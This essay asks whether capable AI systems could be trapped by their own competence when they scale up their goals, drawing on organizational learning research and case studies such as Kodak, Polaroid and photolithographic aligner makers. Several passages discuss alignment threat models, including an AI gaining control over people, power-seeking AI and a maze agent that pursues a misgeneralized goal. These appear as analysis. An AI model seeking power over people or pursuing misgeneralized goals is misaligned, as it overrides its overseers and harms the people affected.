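# Could capable optimizers be trapped by their own competence when scaling their ambitions?

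## What does it mean to be trapped by competence?

Competence traps an agent when its past success causes it to fail at something new. Researchers who study organizations have long described this pattern in firms. A company keeps using the methods that made it rich after they have stopped working, or it takes its success in one business as evidence that it will do well in another. The same could happen to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which can be far better than any person at one kind of work and have no practice at another.

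### Optimizers, agents and domains

An optimizer is a system that searches for actions or plans that score highly by some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) adds that the search has to happen inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A program that compares possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted result is an optimizer. So is the training process that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until the network's outputs score well. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer, depending on whether it learned to plan or only learned a collection of habits. A network that plans can at least look for a new method when its habits fail.

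An agent acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four properties that agents have in varying degrees: their autonomy, their power to affect an environment, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and their generality, meaning the breadth of tasks they can handle. Turning off a light is a simple goal, while choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is complex because it has many subgoals to balance and put in order. An agent scales its ambitions when it moves towards goals that are larger, last longer or need different skills, but its generality may not grow along with its goals.

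A domain is the range of tasks and conditions in which a system has trained or practised. A system that trades shares better than any person or firm would probably still have a domain narrower than share trading as a whole. If it learned on large, busy exchanges in ordinary years, a week in which half the buyers leave the market is outside its domain, even though the system is still buying and selling shares.

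### Superhuman at what?

Calling a system superhuman means little without naming the tasks. The usual example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. These terms come from the Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) scale, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. The scale grades a system's performance by the share of people it beats, from "competent" (half) to "superhuman" (all), and separately classifies the system as narrow or general.

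Even the narrow ratings vary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the original scale puts AlphaGo one step lower, at "virtuoso". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the scale's superhuman narrow systems as the game-playing program AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. "General" on this scale covers only non-physical tasks, so a system could earn the label without being able to run a machine shop.

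*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims generality picks the set. One way to avoid this problem is to require nearly every task. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest, which rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold. A system that met this standard would by definition be good at running factories, so the question of competence traps mostly concerns very capable systems that fall short of it.

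How uneven are real systems? Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task they take the model's score *x*, the human average *μ* and the human standard deviation *σ*, and compute

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

with very large values capped, for instance at 3 in either direction. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these *z* values across all the tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin everywhere gets an index of zero, and so does a model that is equally bad at everything.

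Their worked example uses two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a 2025 mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91. Two tests are far too few for a real profile, and both models are now old. But the visual puzzle score rose from below the human average to above it within one model generation, which is a reason not to treat any particular gap as permanent.

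The gaps are also hard to see from outside. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, and a user who knows only the average performance cannot tell which is which. Metz (2026) gives an example in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. Some months after AI systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of six problems at the International Math Olympiad, a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind.

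### How current models learn

Developers build today's large AI models in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they have a neural network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers after each error. The network learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of reasoning. What it learns depends on what people wrote down, and, as Metz points out, the internet holds comparatively little about the physical world. A pretrained model may have absorbed every manual on factory management without ever running a production line.

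The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns the largest total. A model learning mathematics, for example, can simply receive one point for a correct final answer. The method works best where a computer can check the result, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. It would also suit share trading, since profit is a number and arrives soon. It is poorly suited to winning political support, because the vote may come two years after the conversation that decided it, and nobody can say for certain which conversation that was.

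Any learner of this kind has to divide its effort between exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation, which means using and refining the ones that already work. Suppose the trading system has a good rule for splitting a large order into small ones. It exploits the rule whenever it uses it and explores when it tests a different one, and most such tests lose money. Reinforcement learning by itself shifts the balance toward exploitation, because an action that keeps earning reward becomes more likely and the alternatives get fewer trials. If one of the alternatives would have been better after some practice, the learner may never find out. Organization theorists call this a competency trap, in which good results with an inferior method keep a learner from gaining enough experience with a better one.

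Then the world or the goal changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system trained in and those it now faces. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where all the doors during training happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the doors, as its designers wanted, or it may go skilfully to the red objects, in which case its abilities have carried over but its goal has not. They worry about the second outcome, but in a footnote they allow for a third, in which the agent fails to generalize at all. Competence traps belong in this third category, because the agent is bad at reaching its goal even though the goal may be perfectly clear.

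### Three explanations for one failure

Suppose the trading system now has to secure a steady supply of battery cells by running a factory, and to win the political support that the factory needs for its permits. If it fails at this larger goal, the failure could have any of three causes, which might look alike from the outside.

The system may never have learned the work. It has not scheduled maintenance, noticed a coating machine drifting out of tolerance or talked a town council round. Physical work is a likely place for such a gap. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites, put the success rate of robots on real household tasks at 12%. (A factory is a more orderly place than a kitchen, so the figure is only suggestive.)

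Alternatively, the system has the skills, or could easily learn them, but keeps using its old methods because they worked before. It can explain why manufacturers sign long contracts with suppliers, but small, fast moves and quick exits have earned it reward millions of times. So it drops a supplier whenever another offers a slightly lower price, and a political ally when a poll turns. After a year, no supplier will reserve capacity for it, and its former allies vote against a permit it needs.

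The remaining possibility is that success has made the system overconfident. Its forecasts about shares have been right so often that it puts its chance of running the factory well at 95%. It skips the pilot line, commits all its capital and hires no plant manager. This is overreach, which means attempting a goal outside one's domain because success inside it has inflated one's estimate of the chances. The system is poorly calibrated, meaning that the success rate it predicts for itself doesn't match the rate it achieves. An equally skilled system that accurately estimated its chance at 20% could have bought a working plant with its staff, or left the goal alone.

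Competence traps an agent only if the agent would have done better with less past success. The attachment to old methods and the overconfidence both meet this test. A system with a weaker record would have had less reason to keep its old methods, and might have tried long contracts in the first month. A system that had lost money on a third of its trades would also have had less reason to expect 95% in a factory. The lack of skill is not a trap, because a mediocre trading system knows no more about coating machines than a brilliant one.

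A fair comparison gives both versions of the trading system the same resources, because success brings money as well as habits, and a system with a worse record would have had less to spend on the factory. The comparison also has to separate the effect of success from that of training time. If the developers had spent half of the training on factories, the system would have run the factory better, but that only shows that practice helps. The lack of practice becomes a trap when good trading results are the reason the system never practiced elsewhere.

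Overreach nearly always involves a missing skill, since high confidence does little harm to an agent that can do the job. Less past success would not supply the skill, but it would make the loss smaller. A harder problem is that a record of success can help and hurt at once. The trading system may bring to the factory both excellent demand forecasts and a ruinous way of treating suppliers. The counterfactual question gives only the net result, so it can miss a real hindrance when the benefit is larger.

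For firms, this comparison can only be imagined or estimated statistically, because nobody can rerun a company's history with fewer good years. The experiment is much easier with AI because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people can copy a digital system exactly, including its memory. A researcher can copy a system before and after a long run of rewarded trading, give both copies the same new task and budget, and see which does better.

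### The place of the question in alignment theory

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and what could happen if they do not. Many of its worst scenarios involve an AI that gains control over people, which is about as ambitious as a plan can be. It would require research, engineering, persuasion, political judgement and secrecy, over a long period, against opponents who adapt.

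Some writers expect the necessary skills to arrive together. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work really well in domains far beyond their training environments. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky address the objection that intelligence is many skills in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that if one person is better at one thing and his sister is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that the two are equal. That is a fair answer to the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, but it doesn't establish whether the two thousand skills include the ones a particular plan requires.

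Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more careful on this point. The first premise of his argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that grant significant power when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He includes this breadth in the premise rather than inferring it from skill at something else. The trading system would not qualify on its trading record alone, however much money it made.

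The blogger titotal argues in *The bullseye framework* that training removes an AI's flaws inside its domain but not outside it, so an AI would be especially flawed at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet. One commenter replied that developers may well train AIs in most of the relevant skills, since companies will want systems that can plan strategy and run large organizations. Whether skills also spread without such training is still disputed.

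Titotal's argument is mainly about skills that an AI never acquired, so it weakens each time developers add one of those skills. A competence trap would be harder to fix than a missing skill, because further success in the old domain would strengthen the habits and confidence that cause it. A system could therefore improve on every test its developers run while getting worse at the larger goal.

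## How can success keep a learner on a worse method?

A learner can stay with an inferior method just because it gets better at whatever it does often and does more of whatever has worked. James March, an organization theorist at Stanford University, developed much of this argument with various co-authors between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. The core of the argument doesn't depend on office politics or human psychology, so it applies to any learner that finds out about its options mainly by trying them.

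### Choosing a method while improving it

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as collections of routines. A routine is any settled way of doing things, such as a rule, procedure, technology or strategy, and it usually outlasts the people who carry it out. An organization uses a routine more after meeting a target with it and less after missing one. It also searches for new routines and adopts those that look better.

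If every routine had a fixed payoff, an organization that learned this way would gradually drift towards the best one. But routines improve with use. Some of the earliest measurements came from aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War, where the labour needed to build an airframe fell as the number already built went up. The pattern was roughly

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ

where *C*₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, *C*ₙ the cost of the *n*th and *a* a constant. With *a* = 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth. Levitt and March report that the curve fits production costs reasonably well for many products, though the rate of learning varies a good deal between them.

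Learning therefore happens at two levels. Staff in an office with two software packages learn which one gives better results, and they also become more skilled at the one they use. When they compare the packages, they are comparing an expert's work on one with a beginner's work on the other, so they cannot easily tell how much of the difference comes from each package's potential and how much from practice. As they use a package more, their skill and results improve, which leads them to keep using it.

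This is good if the favoured method has the highest potential. If it doesn't, the organization is in a competency trap. Levitt and March think whole societies can fall into such traps, and give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples.

The risk is greatest when new methods tend to be better than old ones, because the learner has had years of practice with the worse method by the time the better one appears. The risk is lower when the better method has much more potential, or when the learner improves at it quickly, which shortens the clumsy early stage. But a learner that quickly settles on whichever method has done best so far is at more risk, because it will settle before it has practiced the better one enough.

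In very good times, almost any routine will meet its target, so meeting the target is weak evidence that the routine is good. The organization reinforces the routine anyway, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning.

### Two methods, worked through

Suppose a learner has an old method, A, that pays 60 every time. A new method, B, pays

100 − 70 × 0.8ⁿ

after *n* earlier uses. B's potential is 100, and each use closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

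| Trial | A pays | B pays | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 44 | 120 | 74 |
| 3 | 60 | 55.2 | 180 | 129.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 64.2 | 240 | 193.4 |
| 5 | 60 | 71.3 | 300 | 264.7 |
| 6 | 60 | 77.1 | 360 | 341.8 |
| 7 | 60 | 81.6 | 420 | 423.4 |

A learner that always picks the method with the best current payoff never leaves A, because A pays 60 and B pays 30. Forcing it to try B once would not help, because the next trial of B would pay only 44. It would have to break its own rule and use B three times before B paid more than A.

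A learner that knows the curve sees a loss of 50.8 spread over three trials, which it recovers by the seventh. Over a hundred trials, B brings in about 9,650, compared with 6,000 for A.

Changing the numbers in this example shows how Levitt and March's conditions work. If each use of B closed half of the gap, the second trial would yield 65, leaving only one bad trial to get through. If B's potential were 140 and its first trial yielded 70, even the short-sighted learner would switch at once. But if that first trial still yielded 30, the learner would stay with A, so a large gap in potential helps this learner only when some of the gap shows early.

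A learner that is slow to choose does better here. If it alternates between the methods for eight trials, it uses B four times, sees a payoff of 64.2 and moves to B for good. (This assumes that it judges B by its latest result. If it went by B's average so far, it would need seven uses.)

If A's reward is raised to 90, B needs nine uses to overtake it and yields 90.6 on the tenth trial. Over those nine trials, the learner earns 213 less in total than it would have with A, about four times the earlier shortfall, and it doesn't break even until trial 35. If it has only 30 trials left, it should stay with A.

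A payoff of 90 might itself come from long practice. A beginner who would get 30 from either method loses nothing by starting with B, and after 35 trials will have earned more than an expert who kept using A. The expert is then trapped by its own competence in the full sense, because it could have done better with less past success.

*Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) studies a similar choice for investors, between a cheap, mature technology that improves slowly and an expensive young one that improves quickly. As total demand grows, the best plan switches from mostly the old technology to mostly the new one, because larger production gives the new one more opportunity to improve. Switching also becomes more attractive if the new technology starts out cheaper, improves faster or has less erratic costs.

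Demand in that model plays the same role as the number of remaining trials in the example above. An agent that scales up its ambitions will use a better method more, which gives it more opportunity to make up for what it loses by switching. It therefore has a better reason to switch than an agent whose plans stay the same size. This doesn't help the short-sighted learner, because its rule ignores future trials.

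### Why feedback favours exploitation

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) treats the competency trap as one case of a more general problem. The returns from exploitation are more certain than those from exploration, arrive sooner and are felt closer to the people who did the work. For example, refining a product usually produces results sooner and more reliably than basic research does. Any process that adjusts to feedback will therefore tend to improve exploitation faster than exploration, and each improvement makes the next experiment look like a worse use of time. March concludes that such a process can be effective in the short run but destroy itself in the long run.

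He illustrates this with a simulation of an organization and its members. Reality consists of 30 facts, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. The organization has a "code" of official beliefs, which all start at 0.

In each period, wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁, the rate of socialization. The code, in turn, moves towards the majority belief among members who are right about more facts than it is, at a speed that depends on the size of the majority and a second parameter, *p*₂. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, so knowledge improves only through this copying, which also spreads errors.

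March ran 80 simulations for each setting. The beliefs of the members and the code converged until they all agreed, rightly or wrongly, and learning stopped. Organizations learned more when their members were slow to adopt the code, and did best when the code also learned quickly. The code can learn only from members who disagree with it, and those who adopt it quickly give up their correct minority opinions before it can absorb them.

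A group that mixed fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = 0.1) got better results than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow learners produced most of the gains, but most of the gains went to the fast learners, so no member had an obvious reason to be slow.

In another version the world changes, and each fact has a 2% chance of flipping in every period. If the membership stays the same, the code becomes more accurate for a while and then decays until it is no better than chance, because the members have come to agree and the code has no differences left from which to learn the new facts. Giving each member a 10% chance of being replaced in every period prevents the collapse, even though the newcomers know less on average than the people they replace.

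The model is very simple, and the lesson that slow learning is better has limits. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, point out that the original simulations left out both ends of the range of socialization rates. When they simulated the missing rates, they found an optimal rate, which makes sense because members who never learn from the code gain nothing from it. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and exploitation revisited*, added more features of real organizations to the simulation and found that experimentation greatly benefits learning.

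March's article also models a competition in which competence can hurt even when the world doesn't change. Learning usually raises average performance and makes it more reliable. Suppose one competitor's results average half a standard deviation better than everyone else's but vary only half as much. That competitor beats a single rival about two times in three. Against a hundred rivals, it comes first less than one time in a thousand, while an ordinary competitor comes first one time in 101. Winning in a large field takes an extreme result, which reliable methods rarely produce. This drawback doesn't apply to goals that only require doing a job well, such as keeping a factory running.

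### The long run and the larger picture

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, ask what else learning from nearby results leaves out. (They include failures, which successful learners see too seldom and which might have kept their confidence in check.)

Learners neglect the long run because the drawbacks of specializing appear late. Ford became extremely efficient at making the Model T, then had to stop manufacturing for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. A firm could prepare for such changes by acquiring knowledge in advance, but it is hard to know which knowledge it will need. By the time this is clear, it may be too late to learn it. Narrow knowledge with an immediate use is much easier to justify, although broader knowledge would better help the firm adapt.

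A choice that benefits one part of a system may harm the whole. When a firm explores, its rivals can copy its successes without bearing the losses from its failures. Each firm therefore often does best to wait and imitate, but if all of them wait, they have nothing to imitate.

Something similar happens inside a firm when the marketing department tests marketing strategies, the production department tests production methods, and each ignores its effect on the other. This makes sense because nobody can tell what caused a result when everything changes at once. But a problem in how the strategies and methods combine can go unnoticed for a long time. Levinthal and March add that rigid firms may be good for an economy, because they use existing knowledge well and new firms replace them when conditions change. That benefit doesn't extend to the rigid firm itself, or to any single agent that wants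 to keep pursuing its goal.

They also describe how learning at a low level can replace learning at a higher one. If a weapons manufacturer's home government cuts its military budget, the company's managers might find customers abroad. Sales would then recover, and the pressure to reconsider the company's whole strategy would go away. Employees who handle complaints well can similarly spare their bosses from having to fix the cause.

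In the two-method example, refining A so that it yields 70 instead of 60 raises the loss from switching to B from 51 to 87. Each refinement is worthwhile by itself, but together they delay the question of whether A is the right method, and a learner that is very good at refinement can delay it for a very long time.

Power has a similar effect. A firm with a strong market position can set industry standards and impose its products on others where a weaker firm would have to adapt. It becomes skilled at influencing its surroundings and loses practice at responding to them. If it then meets a political, economic or demographic change that it can't control, it may not have time to relearn how to adapt. The trap is hard for the firm to notice because its power shields it from the bad results that would otherwise prompt it to change.

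More exploration does not always solve the problem. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization tries a new method, does badly, drops it and tries another. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to perform poorly until people have practised them. Expectations also fall slowly after disappointments. A learner in this trap would use method B once, get 30 and move on to method C.

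Rapidly rising aspirations can get an agent out of the opposite trap, in which success crowds out exploration. This favours agents that scale up their goals, since a payoff of 60 may meet a modest target but fall well short of a larger one. Organizations tend to search harder when they miss their targets. But the search may only lead the agent to B's first trial, which has a payoff of 30, and the agent still has to persist through the next two.

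### The hot stove effect

A learner can get stuck on a worse method even if practice doesn't change the payoffs, because first impressions are partly luck. A learner that overestimates an option chooses it again and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates an option avoids it and gets no evidence to correct the error. Underestimates therefore persist, which biases learners against novel options and against risky ones, whose early results vary widely. Denrell and March (2001) call this bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

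*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner can come to undervalue an option by trying it less often after poor results, even without avoiding it completely. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate is the average of all its samples. This estimate is −0.141 on average, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one.

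To see why, take a learner whose first two samples average +1. Ten more samples with an expected value of zero dilute this to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two samples average −1, a single further sample leaves an expected estimate of −2/3. Good luck washes out and bad luck persists. For a learner that uses zero as its dividing line, the average error is

−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)]

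where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, *k* is the size of the first sample, and *h* and *l* are the sizes of the second sample after a good and a bad start. The error grows with the noise and vanishes when *h* equals *l*. Denrell proves that it has the same direction for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better first average always leads to a larger second sample. It fades as the samples accumulate.

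This learner processes its data soundly by taking an average. Denrell argues that a negative belief of this kind is not evidence of prejudice or motivated reasoning. A firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after some bad experiences could end up underrating the university even if it evaluated every graduate fairly.

A more sophisticated learner would give less weight to small samples. Denrell therefore considers a Bayesian learner, which starts out knowing how the options' true values are distributed and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. In his example, these values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the sampling rule is the same as before. The bias disappears when averaged over all learners, but most learners still end up believing that their option is worse than average. This happens to 53.4% of learners when the variance of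 the noise is 1, and to 57.7% when it is 5.

The two results are consistent because the pessimists have little evidence, so their beliefs stay fairly close to the average, while the optimists have seen more and can end up much further above it. Perfect reasoning removes the average error, but it can't make up for the evidence that the pessimists never collected.

A learner can sometimes get such evidence without trying the alternative, as when a share trader looks up what happened to shares it didn't buy. A company can't do the same for the profits of a factory it never built. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), an earlier paper by Denrell, finds that information about forgone payoffs makes learners more willing to take risks. Without this information, even a learner that is indifferent to risk and follows an optimal policy may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same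 expected value.

Learners can also miss evidence because of what they pay attention to. Rich and Gureckis show in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that a similar bias can arise when people learn to sort things into categories by looking at only some of their features. If an ignored feature matters, they are unlikely to find out.

Denrell and March note that slower, less precise or more forgetful adaptation reduces the bias because the learner is less quick to repeat its successes. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

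### When staying put is the right choice

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that even a learner that looks ahead can fall into such a trap, which Levinthal and March had blamed on short-sightedness. In its model, a rational learner that balances exploration and exploitation optimally still learns to prefer options that start well and decline over options that start badly and improve, even when the two have the same expected value. The learner sees the decline in an option it keeps using, but it never sees the improvement in an option it gave up on early.

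In an article for Warwick Business School, Denrell draws the stronger conclusion that firms should not try to avoid the competency trap at all, because a method that starts badly may never improve and a manager has no way of knowing whether it will. His example is Kodak, which invented a digital camera in 1975, lost money on the digital cameras it sold and went bankrupt in 2012. Its mistake looks obvious now because we know how digital photography turned out. Firms that failed because they bet on a new technology too early are much less likely to become case studies.

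This is a good warning about hindsight, but the conclusion goes too far. When two options have the same expected value, a learner loses nothing on average by preferring one of them. In the two-method example, B is worth far more than A in the long run, so a learner that knows this should switch.

The choice is harder when the learner doesn't know whether a new method will improve. Suppose only one in ten methods that start at 30 follow B's curve, the rest stay at 30, and the second trial reveals which kind the learner has. If A yields 60 per trial, an unsuccessful test loses a total of 60. With 20 trials left, a successful test gains 454 over staying with A, which is too little to justify the risk at a one-in-ten chance. With 30 trials left, it gains 850, and the learner should run the test.

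So a learner may be right to skip a method that would in fact have been better. Its past success hasn't trapped it on average, because a better old method can't lower the expected total of a learner that chooses optimally and has the odds right. If A had yielded 40, the learner might have tested B and occasionally found that it worked well, but it could follow the same plan with A at 60 and get at least as much.

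Competence can do harm on average only if the learner's choice rule or beliefs are flawed. The learner might choose by current payoffs alone, or it might think that late-blooming methods are rarer than they are. It could easily pick up the second error from its own record, because it would have abandoned most late bloomers before they could improve.

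## Why do successful organizations fail to change?

A firm keeps its knowledge in its staff, machines, reporting lines and relationships with customers. Any of these can keep it using an old method even after some of its people have found a better one. The result is strategic inertia, which means keeping a strategy after conditions have changed enough to make another one better. Perini (2024) defines it more narrowly, as top managers' failure to redirect the firm when a large outside change has made its position unfit for the future. Several causes can act together to produce strategic inertia, and only some of them stem from past success.

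### Core rigidities

*Core capabilities and core rigidities* (Leonard-Barton, 1992) draws on twenty projects to develop new products and processes in five firms. A core capability is the knowledge that gives a firm its advantage. Leonard-Barton divides it into four parts: the skills of the staff, the technical systems they use, the managerial systems that direct and reward them, and the values that determine whose knowledge counts. Earlier writers had often overlooked the values. A core capability becomes a core rigidity when it hinders the change a firm needs.

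A camera maker whose strength is lenses might employ excellent optical engineers, buy them the best design software, promote them to senior posts and listen to them in meetings. If image-processing software then becomes more important than lenses, the firm has to hire programmers, who will have worse tools, no path to promotion and little standing. The change can go badly even if nobody opposes it. The firm can buy new tools in a week, but the belief that good cameras come from good lenses is much harder to replace. This is a competence trap because, if the firm's lenses had been mediocre, the optical engineers would have had less influence and the programmers an easier start.

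Leonard-Barton's cases illustrate how a strength can get in the way, but they don't show how often it does. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, point out that later studies paid little attention to the four parts of a capability and treated a core rigidity as simply its negative side. Almost every failed firm was once good at something, so the term explains very little when used that loosely.

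### New products made from old parts

A change can threaten a successful organization even when it looks small. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes a manufacturer's knowledge of each component from its knowledge of how the components fit together, called architectural knowledge. In the paper's example, a company makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation, while central air conditioning is a radical one because it needs compressors and refrigerants that the company knows nothing about. A portable fan is an architectural innovation. It has much the same blade, motor and controls, but it has to be smaller, the motor sits in the room, and the parts affect one another in new ways.

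The fan company can see that it doesn't understand air conditioning, but the way firms store architectural knowledge may mislead it into thinking it understands portable fans. Once an industry settles on a standard design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and work on improving each part. What they learned about the fit survives in their habits. The blade group and the motor group meet every week because blades and motors affect each other. Control designers have learned to ask about a motor's torque and ignore its materials. An engineer who wants a quieter fan starts with the motor and the housing because that worked last time. These habits save a lot of time, but people follow them without thinking, so when the design changes, the same meetings continue and may cover the wrong subjects.

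Henderson and Clark looked for this effect among makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. They collected cost and sales figures for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technology hardly changed, but the industry went through four architectural innovations, and each one brought a new leader. The table shows shares of cumulative sales up to 1986.

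| Type of aligner | Leading firm | Its share | Its share of the next type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | none listed |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | |

The most detailed story concerns Kasper Instruments, which had about half of the contact aligner market in 1973. In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer during exposure, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them. Kasper was the first firm to add a proximity setting to its machines, but its customers rarely used it.

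The trouble lay in the mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. A contact aligner needs this gap only while an operator lines the two up, so the mechanism's precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner the gap has to be exact and even across the whole wafer, which depends on how the mechanism fits with everything around it. Kasper's engineers made only slight changes to the old mechanism. When customers complained about misalignment, the engineers blamed errors in processing the wafers, which had caused most such problems with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a machine with a redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

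GCA's engineers also called Nikon's stepper a copy at first. Even after they understood the threat, they struggled to match the stepper. Nikon had changed how the optics worked with the rest of the machine, but GCA had organized its engineers by component, which left few of them responsible for how the components worked together.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, since Kasper's engineers misread particular complaints and a particular machine by applying rules that had served them well. It is weaker evidence about how common the mechanism is, because Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly for its several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms. Kasper also had problems with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and rapid turnover among its top managers.

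### Selection for reliability

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argue that customers and investors favour organizations that produce consistent quality and can account for what they did. To do this, an organization must reproduce its structure faithfully from day to day, which makes the structure hard to change. Less reliable organizations fail more often, so the survivors tend to be rigid, even if no one has made a mistake.

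Suppose half of a thousand new firms are rigid and half are flexible. Each year, 5% of the rigid firms and 10% of the flexible ones fail. After 20 years, about 179 rigid firms and 61 flexible ones remain. The rigid share has risen from half to about three quarters, although no firm has become more rigid.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove more generally that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly when organizations are intricate and their structure is opaque. In such organizations, one change sets off others that nobody foresaw, and the firm loses time and business while it reorganizes.

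On this account, a successful firm is rigid because rigidity helped it survive. It would be just as hard to change if it had earned less, so structural inertia by itself is not a competence trap. Success can still increase inertia indirectly, since successful firms grow older and larger, and Hannan and Freeman expect inertia to increase with age and size.

Firms can also get into the habit of changing. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, followed US airlines from 1962 to 1985 and found that an airline was more likely to make a kind of change if it had made that kind before. This looks like the same attachment to familiar routines, but here the routine is a way of reorganizing. A firm could keep reorganizing without ever trying the kind of change it needs.

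### Polaroid

Polaroid is the standard example of a firm that developed a new technology and failed to use it. Edwin Land founded the company in 1937 and introduced the first instant camera in 1948. Its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid*, a lecture by Davies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses the company's response to digital photography to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. Two beliefs held by Polaroid's managers explain most of its failure to adapt.

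One belief was that new technology creates its own market. Polaroid spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70 camera, which it launched in 1972, and its managers saw little value in market research. The other belief was that the money in photography comes from film. Routes2Market's *Poloroid Redux* (2009), a summary of the study, explains that Polaroid at first made a profit on both cameras and film, then cut camera prices to sell more film at higher margins. This worked so well that managers came to believe the company could not make money on cameras.

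Polaroid moved into digital imaging very early because of its faith in technology. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging. By the early 1990s the group had a working digital camera prototype with a resolution of about a million pixels. Giovanni Gavetti calls this consumer camera arguably the first of its kind in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, published by the Tuck School of Business.

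Polaroid's belief about film then hindered its work on digital cameras. A digital camera uses no film, so the company would have to earn its profit on the camera itself. A manager hired from outside described a constant five-year fight with senior executives. When the digital group offered them a 38% margin, the executives answered, "I can get 70 percent on film."

The executives preferred Helios, a medical imaging system that Polaroid had started developing in 1986. It printed on dry film, so it fitted the old business model. According to the website Enterprise Garage, Helios received up to four times as much funding as digital cameras. It failed commercially, and Polaroid eventually sold it. The company had already sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993, and it didn't release its own digital camera until 1996, at a price of $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90% of Polaroid's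 revenue still came from its established products, and in 2001 the company went bankrupt.

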